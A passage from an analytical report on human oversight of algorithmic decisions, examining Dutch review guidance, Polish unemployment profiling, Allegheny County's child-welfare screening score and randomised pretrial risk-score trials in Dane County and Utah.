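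In the authority's view, the profiling has no significant effect on these people, since they get the assessment they asked for. That is legally coherent, but it does not help someone who would have benefited from a check. Elsewhere in its advice, though, the authority says that a government may not use automation only to protect itself from mistakes, and that the software should also detect signs that a citizen has made a costly error. In the example, if the rules selected 100 of the 200 overpayments, officials would correct 80 of those 100, even if they reviewed files no better than before. The state secretaries' reply to Çapkurt does not discuss people whom the software never selects.

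### Designing the reviewer's job

The authority consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version in July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical tools for organisations that use algorithms for tasks such as assessing loan or job applications. The March draft, which is available in English, contains dozens of questions for organisations but is expressly not intended as a checklist. When the authority applied the July version to the tax administration in August, it focused on whether officials have all the relevant data, broadly understand the system, and are able and willing to go against it. It added that time pressure or an unclear system could make a decision solely automated even with an official present.

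The draft explains most of its recommendations by describing something that might go wrong. It also cites research for some of them, but much of that research shows that the problem exists, not that the recommended solution works.

#### What the reviewer knows

Reviewers should have information that the system lacks, because with only the software's data they can do little more than repeat its reasoning. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees in the diary that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The example is convincing, but the benefits team also collected information that the model did not have, and apparently used some of it to look for confirmation of the score. Extra documents may help only if the reviewer reads them with an open mind, which requires knowing why the software selected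 the case. Asking for more information also takes the time of the person under review and may feel like an accusation.

The draft also calls for reviewers to use discretion, so that rigid rules don't decide unusual cases. It describes discretion as the hardest element to define, and lists empathy, experience and moral ability among the definitions attempted in the literature. A precise-looking score can weaken discretion. In another example, an interviewer doubts that a candidate has leadership qualities, but the algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may defer to the score because an impression is harder to explain precisely. The draft proposes having reviewers decide some cases before they see the output. This shows whether they are using their own judgement, but discretion can also bring in their prejudices, and the draft cites no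 measurement of which effect is larger. Amsterdam's six-question checklist was a compromise, intended to keep staff from merely confirming the score while making them ask the same questions about everyone.

Competence means that reviewers could make the decision themselves and understand roughly how the software reaches its result. Without that understanding, they would have to redo the whole assessment or take the result on trust. If a decision requires both medical and statistical expertise, for example, the draft suggests a team. Training should cover which inputs matter most, how often the software is wrong and which groups it flags more often. It should also warn about automation bias; as evidence, the draft cites research on London police officers who overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition.

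It is much less certain that training cures automation bias. Expertise did little to protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment or the participants in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, though neither study tested a course on the bias. The most useful item on the draft's training list may be the software's error rate, because reviewers would then know how many mistakes to expect. An official who knows that 70% of selected returns are correct has less reason to keep searching until they find an error. The tax administration would first have to calculate this rate for each rule.

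#### What the reviewer sees, and when

There is better evidence that the order in which information appears matters. People tend to hold on to the first thing they learn, so a file that opens with "potential fraudster" may affect how a reviewer reads the rest. The draft cites a 2021 study by Green and Chen for the finding that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. Benk and Miller's results suggest the same, so it makes sense to show the facts before the score and to avoid a red warning label. It is uncertain how much these changes would improve accuracy, because reviewers who rely less on the score may also reject more of its correct results.

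The order of a list can affect who gets investigated even when the reviewer judges every file fairly. The draft warns that sorting people alphabetically by place could expose residents of Amsterdam to more investigations than those of Zoetermeer. It cites no study, but simple arithmetic supports the warning. If 50 files arrive each day and staff have time for 30, the last 20 in alphabetical order are never checked. Putting the files in random order removes the problem at no cost.

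To keep reviews from becoming routine, the draft proposes control questions, varied presentation and occasional cases without any algorithm. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the software selected. Reviewers then know that some files were chosen at random, which makes it harder to assume that each contains something wrong. Some people whom the software would never select also get checked. These extra people have to answer questions although nothing suggests a mistake, so random selection works best where officials can complete the check from the file. Varied presentation is more doubtful, since the draft warns that a different display can change the decision. Two people with identical returns could get different outcomes because one official saw a score and another saw an explanation.

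Timing concerns whether the reviewer becomes involved before or after the software has reached a conclusion. A teacher who receives the label "slacker" for a pupil can accept or reject it, while one who receives attendance and test results can draw a different conclusion, such as that the pupil is ill. The draft's argument that earlier involvement is likely to be more meaningful is reasonable, but it is not an experimental result. The draft also says that a thorough check at the end can be meaningful.

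#### Whether the reviewer is free to disagree

The draft sets no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision. Its questions for organisations cover how many cases each reviewer handles and whether there are daily targets. Its evidence is a description of content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each item, low pay and little legal or technical training. This shows how a review can become a token one, but not how much detection improves when a review takes, say, twenty minutes instead of ten, which a tax office would need to know to set a workload. With 408 flagged applications, each extra ten minutes per review adds 68 hours of work.

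Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. The draft describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an employee and immediately sees that it concerns someone else, but has never learned how to change the record. Harsh punishment for mistakes can also stop reviewers from overriding the software, because a reviewer who overrides it and is wrong can't blame the software, as one who followed it could. The labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which extra work discouraged corrections, supports at least part of this concern. The draft says organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes but should still check the quality of their work. These aims conflict, and the draft acknowledges that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm.

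The recommendation to support staff has the least evidence behind it. The draft suggests confidential advisers, help from colleagues and shared decisions to relieve people who make serious decisions quickly and alone. These measures may well be good for staff, but the draft cites no evidence that they help staff find more errors. Sharing a decision could even weaken a review if each team member assumes that another has read the file.

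The Dutch draft and the European Data Protection Supervisor agree that an organisation must not hold the reviewer responsible for a bad system. The draft covers how to organise the review and leaves aside whether an algorithm suits the task, although it warns that detailed questions about the review can distract from an unethical decision. The Supervisor's warning about poorly tested software applies to an earlier stage. At the tax administration, more than half of the selection systems rested on general experience or on no recorded basis, so officials would have faced that problem however well their employer had designed their screens.

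## Job centres in Poland and a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania: when staff may overrule the score

The Dutch guidance asks organisations to let reviewers disagree with the software. Polish job centres let staff do so from 2014 to 2019, but according to early figures, staff changed only about six results in every 1,000. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff rejected the software's strongest recommendation about a third of the time, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Formal permission to overrule a score therefore explains little about how often staff do it.

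### Three profiles for the unemployed

From May 2014, Polish job centres assigned everyone who registered as unemployed to one of three "assistance profiles". Software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, came from data the job centre already had, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview.

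The labour ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a leak and a lawsuit by the digital rights organisation Panoptykon made them public. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains the scoring. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and being a woman earned one point. A higher total supposedly meant worse chances of finding work. Up to 22 points led to profile I, 23 to 59 to profile II, and 60 or more to profile III.

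A single answer could decide a person's profile. Suppose Mr Kowalski has 57 points from the other questions when the counsellor asks for his main reason for registering. If he says he wants job offers, he gets no more points and ends up in profile II, but if he says he needs health insurance, which comes with registration, he gets four more and ends up in profile III. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that 41% of those who registered in the first half of 2019 named health insurance as their main reason.

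| Profile | What it opened | What it closed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, plus training or a business grant in justified cases | Most other programmes |
| II | The full range, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs | Nothing |
| III | Special programmes and outsourced services, if the local job centre offered any | All regular programmes |

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 2–5% of the unemployed were in profile I, two thirds in profile II and about 30% in profile III. Few job centres ran the special programmes, so people in profile III got very little help. Staff at one job centre met people in profile II as often as once a week and those in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One advantage of profile III was that people could keep their health insurance without having to look for work.

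The ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of the unemployed in profile II and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It chose these proportions for practical and budgetary reasons, without statistically analysing what people needed or how likely they were to find work. This makes it hard to say what a wrong profile would be. Ms Novak's bank can compare its estimates with later defaults, but nothing that happened to Mr Kowalski later would prove that he had belonged in profile II.

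### How often counsellors changed the profile

Counsellors had the final say, but to change a profile they had to select another one and type a justification. A warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors they could make a change if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers, and advised them to hide the questionnaire from that person during the interview. The ministry seems to have seen overrides mainly as a defence against people who lied, and less as a way to correct the software.

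The often-quoted override rate of 0.58% comes from a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the figure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* without giving the exact period, but the letter's date means it can cover at most the first year and a half of a system that lasted five years. AlgorithmWatch also describes the rate of just under one in 100 as an early statistic. In later work, the two sociologists say only that corrections stayed below 4%. The rate for the whole period could therefore be 0.58% or several times higher, and the 2015 letter does not establish which.

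The same letter said that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so changing 0.58% of profiles meant between one and two changes per counsellor. Many counsellors evidently knew how to override the software, but very few can have done so often.

### Why they seldom used the option

The simplest explanation is lack of time. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Staff who ask 16 questions in four minutes have 15 seconds for each and no time to consider whether the resulting profile makes sense. If typing a justification takes two minutes, an override extends a four-minute interview to six.

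Staff also knew that the ministry could check every change they made to a profile, while nobody asked them to justify accepting one. AlgorithmWatch reports that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Accepting profile III could also save a counsellor work. One told the researchers it was a big plus that she didn't have to take care of these people, because it left more time for those she could help. Moving Mr Kowalski from profile III to profile II could have meant seeing him every week instead of twice a year. The job centres also had a financial reason to concentrate on people who were likely to find work, which a manager called "picking raisins". The ministry paid bonuses to centres with high success rates.

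Many job centres still criticised the system. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, described by Flaszyńska, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 87.8% considered the list of services allowed in each profile inappropriate. Counsellors could change a person's profile but not this list. A counsellor who thought that someone in profile III was ready for a training course could offer it only by declaring in writing that the profile was wrong.

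*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that this reluctance to override depended on policy and organisation. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technological factors, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on people's cognitive limitations. The Polish evidence supports this criticism. A course on automation bias might have made counsellors more sceptical of the software, but they would still have had four minutes for each interview.

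### Changing the answers instead of the profile

Counsellors could also influence the profile before the software calculated it. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, although people often mentioned both.

Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless people, since lacking an address was not on the list of difficulties. Some ticked the answer that seemed closest, such as "too much competition", when the person's only problem was the lack of an address. Others asked further questions to find out whether the person also had a listed difficulty, such as poor health. Some made sure the person was placed in profile III, whatever the score. Conditional answers caused similar trouble. If someone would commute two hours each way, but only for a good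 salary, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute.

Much of this was unavoidable, because the counsellor had to choose an answer. But an answer can move a person across a cut-off, and the system would then record that the counsellor accepted the result. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, counsellors openly change six profiles and produce a different profile in another 60 by choosing a convenient answer. The official override rate would be 0.6%, although staff had determined the outcome in 6.6% of cases. Neither the ministry's published figures nor the fieldwork shows how often counsellors in Poland chose answers to get a different profile.

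Counsellors who adjusted answers may have helped some people and harmed others. An open override at least leaves a reason that someone can check, whereas an adjusted answer leaves a false or doubtful statement in the file, and the person could not see what the counsellor had ticked. The questionnaire began to circulate online, and according to Flaszyńska some unemployed people also manipulated their answers, aiming for profile III so that the job centre would leave them alone.

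A job centre could check its own data for signs that counsellors were secretly adjusting answers. If counsellors who knew the scoring rules were keeping people out of profile III, unusually many totals would fall just below 60 and unusually few just above. Counsellors who didn't know the rules would leave no such pattern, so it would also help if the software saved every answer that a counsellor later changed. Those records would still not reveal a counsellor who chose a convenient answer before entering it.

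The low override rate could mean that the profiles were usually right, that counsellors accepted them passively, or that counsellors corrected them by changing the answers. There is some evidence against the first explanation. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that people misunderstood some of the questions in most of the job centres it inspected, which could lead to unsuitable profiles. The interview times suggest that counsellors were passive, while the fieldwork shows that some adjusted answers. *Human in the Loop* (2025), a seminar announcement from ITA, summarises Sztandar-Sztanderska's research as evidence that staff relied too much on the algorithm. That is a reasonable judgement of how they worked, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the ministry never defined a correct profile.

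### How profiling ended

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016, partly because unemployed people had no adequate way to appeal against their profiles. The labour minister replied that an appeal body would have to assess an interview that nobody had recorded. That difficulty was real, but the ministry could have solved it by keeping better records.

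The Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal but objected to the rules on data. Its unanimous judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), held that the provision under which the minister had regulated profiling was unconstitutional, because parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the job centres could use. The Tribunal gave the legislature 12 months before the provision lapsed. The case therefore did not settle whether a counsellor who accepts 994 of 1,000 profiles is really reviewing them.

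Parliament abolished profiling from June 2019, after criticism from the audit office, the data protection authority and civil society groups. The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. Flaszyńska reports that the formula for its scales stayed the same, but counsellors no longer have to calculate a score and can write answers in their own words. They can now record that someone is homeless, and the score no longer restricts which services they may offer.

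### The hotline score and the supervisor

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the call worker a score from 1 to 20.

The tool uses two statistical models. For each child, one estimates the probability that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and the other estimates the probability of another report. The tool converts each probability to the 20-point scale and shows only the highest result, so for a family with three children it shows the highest of six scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", but the call worker may still screen the report out if a supervisor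 approves.

The county intended the tool mainly for inconclusive calls and did not expect call workers to follow the score every time. The workers also considered what the caller said, any recent investigations and how many more investigations the county could handle.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake. The tool therefore missed parts of some families' history and displayed scores that were too low or too high, mostly by a small amount. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to find out whether call workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores it did show and the call workers' decisions.

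The data cover January 2015 to December 2017 and exclude reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports in which a call worker had a real choice.

The researchers first checked whether the tool had influenced staff at all, since staff who ignore every score will also ignore the wrong ones. The county still investigated about 45% of reports overall, probably because it had staff for no more, but the selection changed. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

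The effect of the fault appears in reports that looked similar on the screen but should have had different scores.

| What the screen showed | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all other reports | about 30% |

If call workers had relied only on what the screen showed, they would have ordered investigations in about the same share of cases with the same displayed score, whether or not that score was correct. Instead, they were twice as likely to order an investigation when a displayed score of 11–15 was too low. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label as often as families for whom it appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

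Call workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They screened out 43% of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all reports with that label, so the share for correctly labelled reports must have been below 34%. Workers were therefore more likely to override a mistaken label than a correct one, but most of the affected families were still investigated. Many of these families probably had correct scores only slightly below 18, so some of the investigations may have been sensible. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that call workers corrected overestimates at lower scores. This may be because workers could find a missing entry by opening the family's records, but had no similar clue when a score was too high.

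Later decisions gave some support to the call workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the rest. However, the same agency made these decisions too. Nobody visited the families whose reports call workers had screened out, so the study can't show how many children came to harm because a report was wrongly screened out.

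### What the faulty-score study can establish

The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the tool's intended output, but even the intended score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. The study is therefore good evidence that call workers compensated for missing data, but it does not measure what share of all the tool's mistakes they caught.

Call workers also didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. A worker who read about earlier neglect in the county's records might have ordered an investigation without thinking much about the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. The staff apparently made many good decisions about individual families while the fault continued to affect others. Like the Dutch tax officials who see one return at a time, they could not easily notice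 a pattern.

The fault was an accident, so the researchers could not control which families it affected. Families with a long history in the records had more data for the tool to miss, but also more for the call worker to read. The results may be less favourable for errors that cannot be detected from the file. But a randomised trial that deliberately showed staff wrong scores for real children would be unethical, and laboratory volunteers might take invented calls less seriously.

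### Race and the value of disagreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of reports about Black children fell slightly after the launch, while those about white children rose slightly. The way staff followed the mandatory label did not worsen existing racial differences, and the investigation rate for families who should have had the label did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

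*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of hotline decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% with call workers making the decisions. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

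A smaller gap alone doesn't prove good judgement. If a tool recommended investigating 70% of reports about one group and 50% of reports about another, and staff reversed a quarter of its recommendations at random, the shares would become 60% and 50%. The gap would halve even though nobody had read a file. The interviews make it much more likely that call workers reduced the gap through judgement, but people don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. To find out whether the children were better off, researchers would also have to know which of the changed decisions were right.

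### Why the two groups acted differently

The override rates are not directly comparable, because the Polish rate covers every profile, while the American rate of 34% covers only reports with the mandatory label. Still, the gap is so large that this difference in coverage is unlikely to explain all of it.

The formal steps required to disagree don't explain the difference either. Asking a supervisor for approval seems at least as demanding as typing a justification, yet call workers disagreed with the score far more often. They probably had better reasons to. They had the caller's account and hundreds of items of data, some of which the tool had read wrongly. A Polish counsellor had only a conversation of a few minutes, and had already converted it into the answers that produced the score. A counsellor who had recorded "homeless" as "too much competition" could learn nothing new from the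 total.

Limited resources may also have encouraged staff to overrule the score in Allegheny County and discouraged it in Poland. Allegheny County could investigate only some reports, so staff who screened out a doubtful high-scoring case had more time for another family. In Poland, accepting profile III saved staff time immediately, while questioning it created work.

Call workers had also learned to make the decision before the tool existed. Polish counsellors' earlier experience was of a different task. Before 2014 they selected people for programmes using legal categories such as age and long-term unemployment, whereas profiling required them to judge motivation and "employability" without legal criteria. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether call workers hired after the launch would correct wrong scores equally well. The county could test this by having staff hired before and after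 August 2016 review the same old reports, some with deliberately altered scores. This would put no family at risk, because the county would already have decided every case.

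## Judges and pretrial risk scores: a randomised trial of a recommendation

In Allegheny County, researchers could study how staff treat wrong scores only because the software happened to fail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers planned their test in advance. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges there received a computed risk score in about half of the hearings at which they decided whether to release a newly arrested person, so researchers could compare decisions made with and without the software's recommendation.

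The GDPR does not apply to American courts, and similar decisions by European criminal courts would fall under the separate 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. Banks and public agencies in the EU can still copy the trial's design.

### Release, bail and the score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person until trial. Because the person has not been found guilty, there is broad agreement that judges should avoid jail unless the risks of release are high. In Dane County, the main choice is between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (a sum the person must deposit before leaving). Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, while some given a signature bond stay in jail, for example because the immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

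The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts how people will behave if they are released before trial. Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* explains that scientists built it from past data, with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and has a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different places.

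The judge in Dane County also had information that the software lacked. A police officer's sworn statement described the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes told the judge about the person's job and family, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. The Dutch guidance on human review calls for this kind of extra information.

### Even and odd case numbers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the court randomised its cases. Each case received a number as it entered the system, and court staff calculated the scores for every case. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number was next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

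The paper appeared in a journal in 2023 and covers 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest. The judge saw the score for 948 of them and not for the other 943. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of these data. The data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the paper presents its results as an illustration of a method. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), was submitted to the county in January 2024 and is the place to start for a verdict on the PSA in Dane County.

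The judge gave a signature bond in 75% of cases without the score and 74% with it, so the score hardly affected how many people went free. It had some effect on who went free, since the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and 76% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the increase at 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

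An override rate alone does not show how much the software influenced decisions. If the county had recorded only the cases with a printout, an observer would have seen the judge follow the software three times out of four and might have suspected automation bias. The 70% figure shows that the judge would have made most of those decisions anyway. Similarly, a group of Spanish police officers who did not see VioGén's output would have shown how much of their colleagues' agreement the software caused.

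The 70% may be a little too high, because the same judge handled both kinds of case and may have learned from the printouts which people tend to get high scores.

### What nobody can observe

To find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know what each person would have done on a signature bond. They can know this only for people who got one. If someone on cash bail stays in jail and commits no crime, that person may be harmless or may just have had no opportunity. Someone who pays the bail may behave well to get the money back. Ms Novak's bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see.

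Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A wrongful release is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and an unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond. Imai, Jiang and colleagues published the counts below.

| Per 1,000 people | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (wrongful release) | 224 | 213 |
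| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct release) | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail, necessary | ? | ? |
| Cash bail, unnecessary | ? | ? |
| All cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Nobody can fill in the question marks, but randomisation lets us calculate the difference between the two columns. Case numbers determined the groups, so apart from chance both contain the same share of people who would have had no new arrest if released on a signature bond. Suppose there are 700 such people in every 1,000. Without the score, the judge released 524 of them, so the other 176 got unnecessary bail. With the score, the judge released 531, so 169 got unnecessary bail, seven fewer than without it.

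If the true number is 600, the judge set unnecessary bail for 76 people without the score and 69 with it, which is still seven fewer. The unknown number N always cancels out:

(N − 531) − (N − 524) = −7

The group with the score therefore had 7 fewer unnecessary bails and 11 fewer wrongful releases per 1,000 people, or 18 fewer errors in total. But in groups of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 70 in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups, found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total. An earlier, longer version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant change for missed court dates or violent crime.

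The score may still have been useful. With N at 700, the judge alone made 400 errors per 1,000 people. A trial of this size could have missed a reduction to 350, which would be well worth having.

The calculation also depends on two assumptions. The first is that showing the judge the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. This could fail if a judge told someone at the hearing that a computer had rated them dangerous, and hearing that changed how the person behaved. The second is that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. If the judge learned from the printouts and applied what they learned to every case, decisions in the two groups would be more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of the score.

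Even if both assumptions hold, the method shows only the difference in the judge's errors between the two groups. It can't show how many there were in either group, so it does not give a detection rate.

### Why the score alone is harder to assess

No group in the trial had its bail decided by the score alone, but researchers can still calculate what the score would have recommended for each person and compare that with the judge's decision. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree can show a difference in accuracy. There were 284 such cases in the group without printouts.

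In 195 of these cases, the score recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. If 75 of the 195 had a new arrest, the score would have been right about those 75 and the judge about the other 120, so the score would have made 45 more errors than the judge.

In the other 89 cases, the score recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows whether the defendant would have been arrested again if released. If all 89 would have been, the score would have been wrong about all of them and made 134 more errors than the judge overall. If none would have been, the judge was wrong about all 89, and the score would have made 44 fewer errors overall. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes and not from chance.

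In the other group, where the judge saw the score, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in only 70 of 948 cases. Because the two groups are comparable, researchers can use one to estimate some of the outcomes missing from the other.

The bounds are more informative for unnecessary bail. In the example, the score would have set unnecessary bail for 120 people whom the judge released, while the judge set it for at most 89 whom the score would have released. The score's total would therefore be at least 31 higher than the judge's, whatever the missing outcomes are. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no clear difference in wrongful releases.

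Whether the judge or the score alone is better depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better. In the 2024 version, when only violent crime counted as a bad outcome, the judge was preferable from a ratio of 0.35. Only about 5% of people had a new arrest for violence, so by that standard nearly all cash bail is unnecessary, and the score does badly because it is harsher than the judge.

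Researchers can use the same method to test any software that can process the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it would also have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge. This result is a poor guide to how current models would do, but researchers could test one without running a new trial.

The paper also examines when the judge should see the score. Under the best rule it found, the judge would see the score only for people with fairly high scores and the flag for violence, which would reduce the judge's error rate by just one percentage point.

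### The same score in Utah

In a second trial, the PSA had a clearer effect on judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police officer's account of the arrest and any criminal history they looked up. For a randomly chosen half of the defendants, they also saw the PSA.

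In Utah the judges were much harsher than the score, whereas in Dane County the score had usually been harsher than the judge when they disagreed. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release without cash bail, Utah judges set cash bail for about 80% when they did not see the PSA and about 72% when they did. The trial's published percentages allow the same calculation as for Dane County, with new arrests counted over two years.

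| Per 1,000 people | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail, then a new arrest | 22 | 30 |
| Release without cash bail, no new arrest | 161 | 206 |
| Cash bail | 817 | 764 |

Seeing the score therefore led to 45 fewer unnecessary bails and 8 more wrongful releases per 1,000 people. Someone who considers a wrongful release up to five times as bad as an unnecessary bail would call this an improvement, while someone who considers it at least six times as bad would say the score made decisions worse.

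*Triage Score* argues that even this comparison is incomplete, because it considers only what people would do after release. Some people would be arrested again whether or not the judge set cash bail. The method used in Dane County counts bail as the correct decision for them, although it prevents nothing. For others, bail could make things worse, because someone who loses a job while in jail might commit a crime that they would not have committed if they had stayed at home.

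To take these people into account, researchers need to know how cash bail affects behaviour, and randomising the score is not enough to establish that. The Utah analysis also assumes that two people with the same file are comparable even if only one got cash bail. This is fairly plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the documents the judges saw, including the police accounts, which they analysed with the help of a language model. It would be much less plausible in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the judge things that were never recorded in the data. The paper's conclusion still depends on a value judgement about cash bail. The more weight one gives to the burden of cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the score turn out better.

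The two trials do not show why the score had a larger effect in Utah. The Utah judges heard from no lawyers, so the printout may have made up more of the information they had. Without the score, they also set cash bail for more than 80% of people, so there were more decisions that a lenient recommendation could change.

### Unequal use of the same score

A score can affect groups differently even if it doesn't use race or gender as an input. In Dane County, the judge gave signature bonds to 79% of women and 74% of men without the score, and to 84% of women and 72% of men with it. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai, Jiang and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive, which is fair, because only 400 of the 1,891 people were women and a change of this size could be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

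Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied race in online experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), more than 500 participants read short descriptions of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate. Seeing it made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's own.

The algorithm also influenced participants differently depending on the defendant's race. When it gave a higher risk than people would have estimated unaided, its upward influence on their estimates was about 26% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose people unaided would estimate a 40% risk for both a white and a Black defendant, and the algorithm gives both 60%. If participants raise their estimate for the white defendant to 50%, they raise it for the Black defendant to 52.6%. An audit of the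 algorithm would not detect this difference, because the algorithm gave both defendants the same score.

Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, which the Dutch draft guidance cites, examined people's estimates of risk separately from their decisions. Its 2,140 participants acted as officials deciding on pretrial release or government home-improvement loans. Seeing the algorithm's assessment made them give risk more weight in their decisions. This increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the pretrial task and reduced the aid granted by 8.3% in the loan task. A reviewer can therefore predict risk more accurately and still make decisions that serve the programme's purpose less well.

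The participants were members of the public, who had never set bail and faced no consequences if a defendant committed a crime. Two older studies from Kentucky provide some evidence about judges, who may behave differently. In 2011 the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason. Kentucky used its own scoring tool at first and replaced it with the PSA in 2013.

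Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared decisions before and after the law in more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and even that increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. A test in the first months would have overstated the law's effect, which is a good reason to repeat a test after a year or two.

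Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) looked at the initial bail decision and found that racial disparities grew after the law, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Release rate after the law |
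|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 900 | 100 | 60% |
| County B | 500 | 500 | 45% |

After the law, 765 of the 1,400 white defendants (55%) and 285 of the 600 Black defendants (48%) go free without cash bail. This seven-point gap has opened even though every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so training individual judges to avoid bias would not close it.

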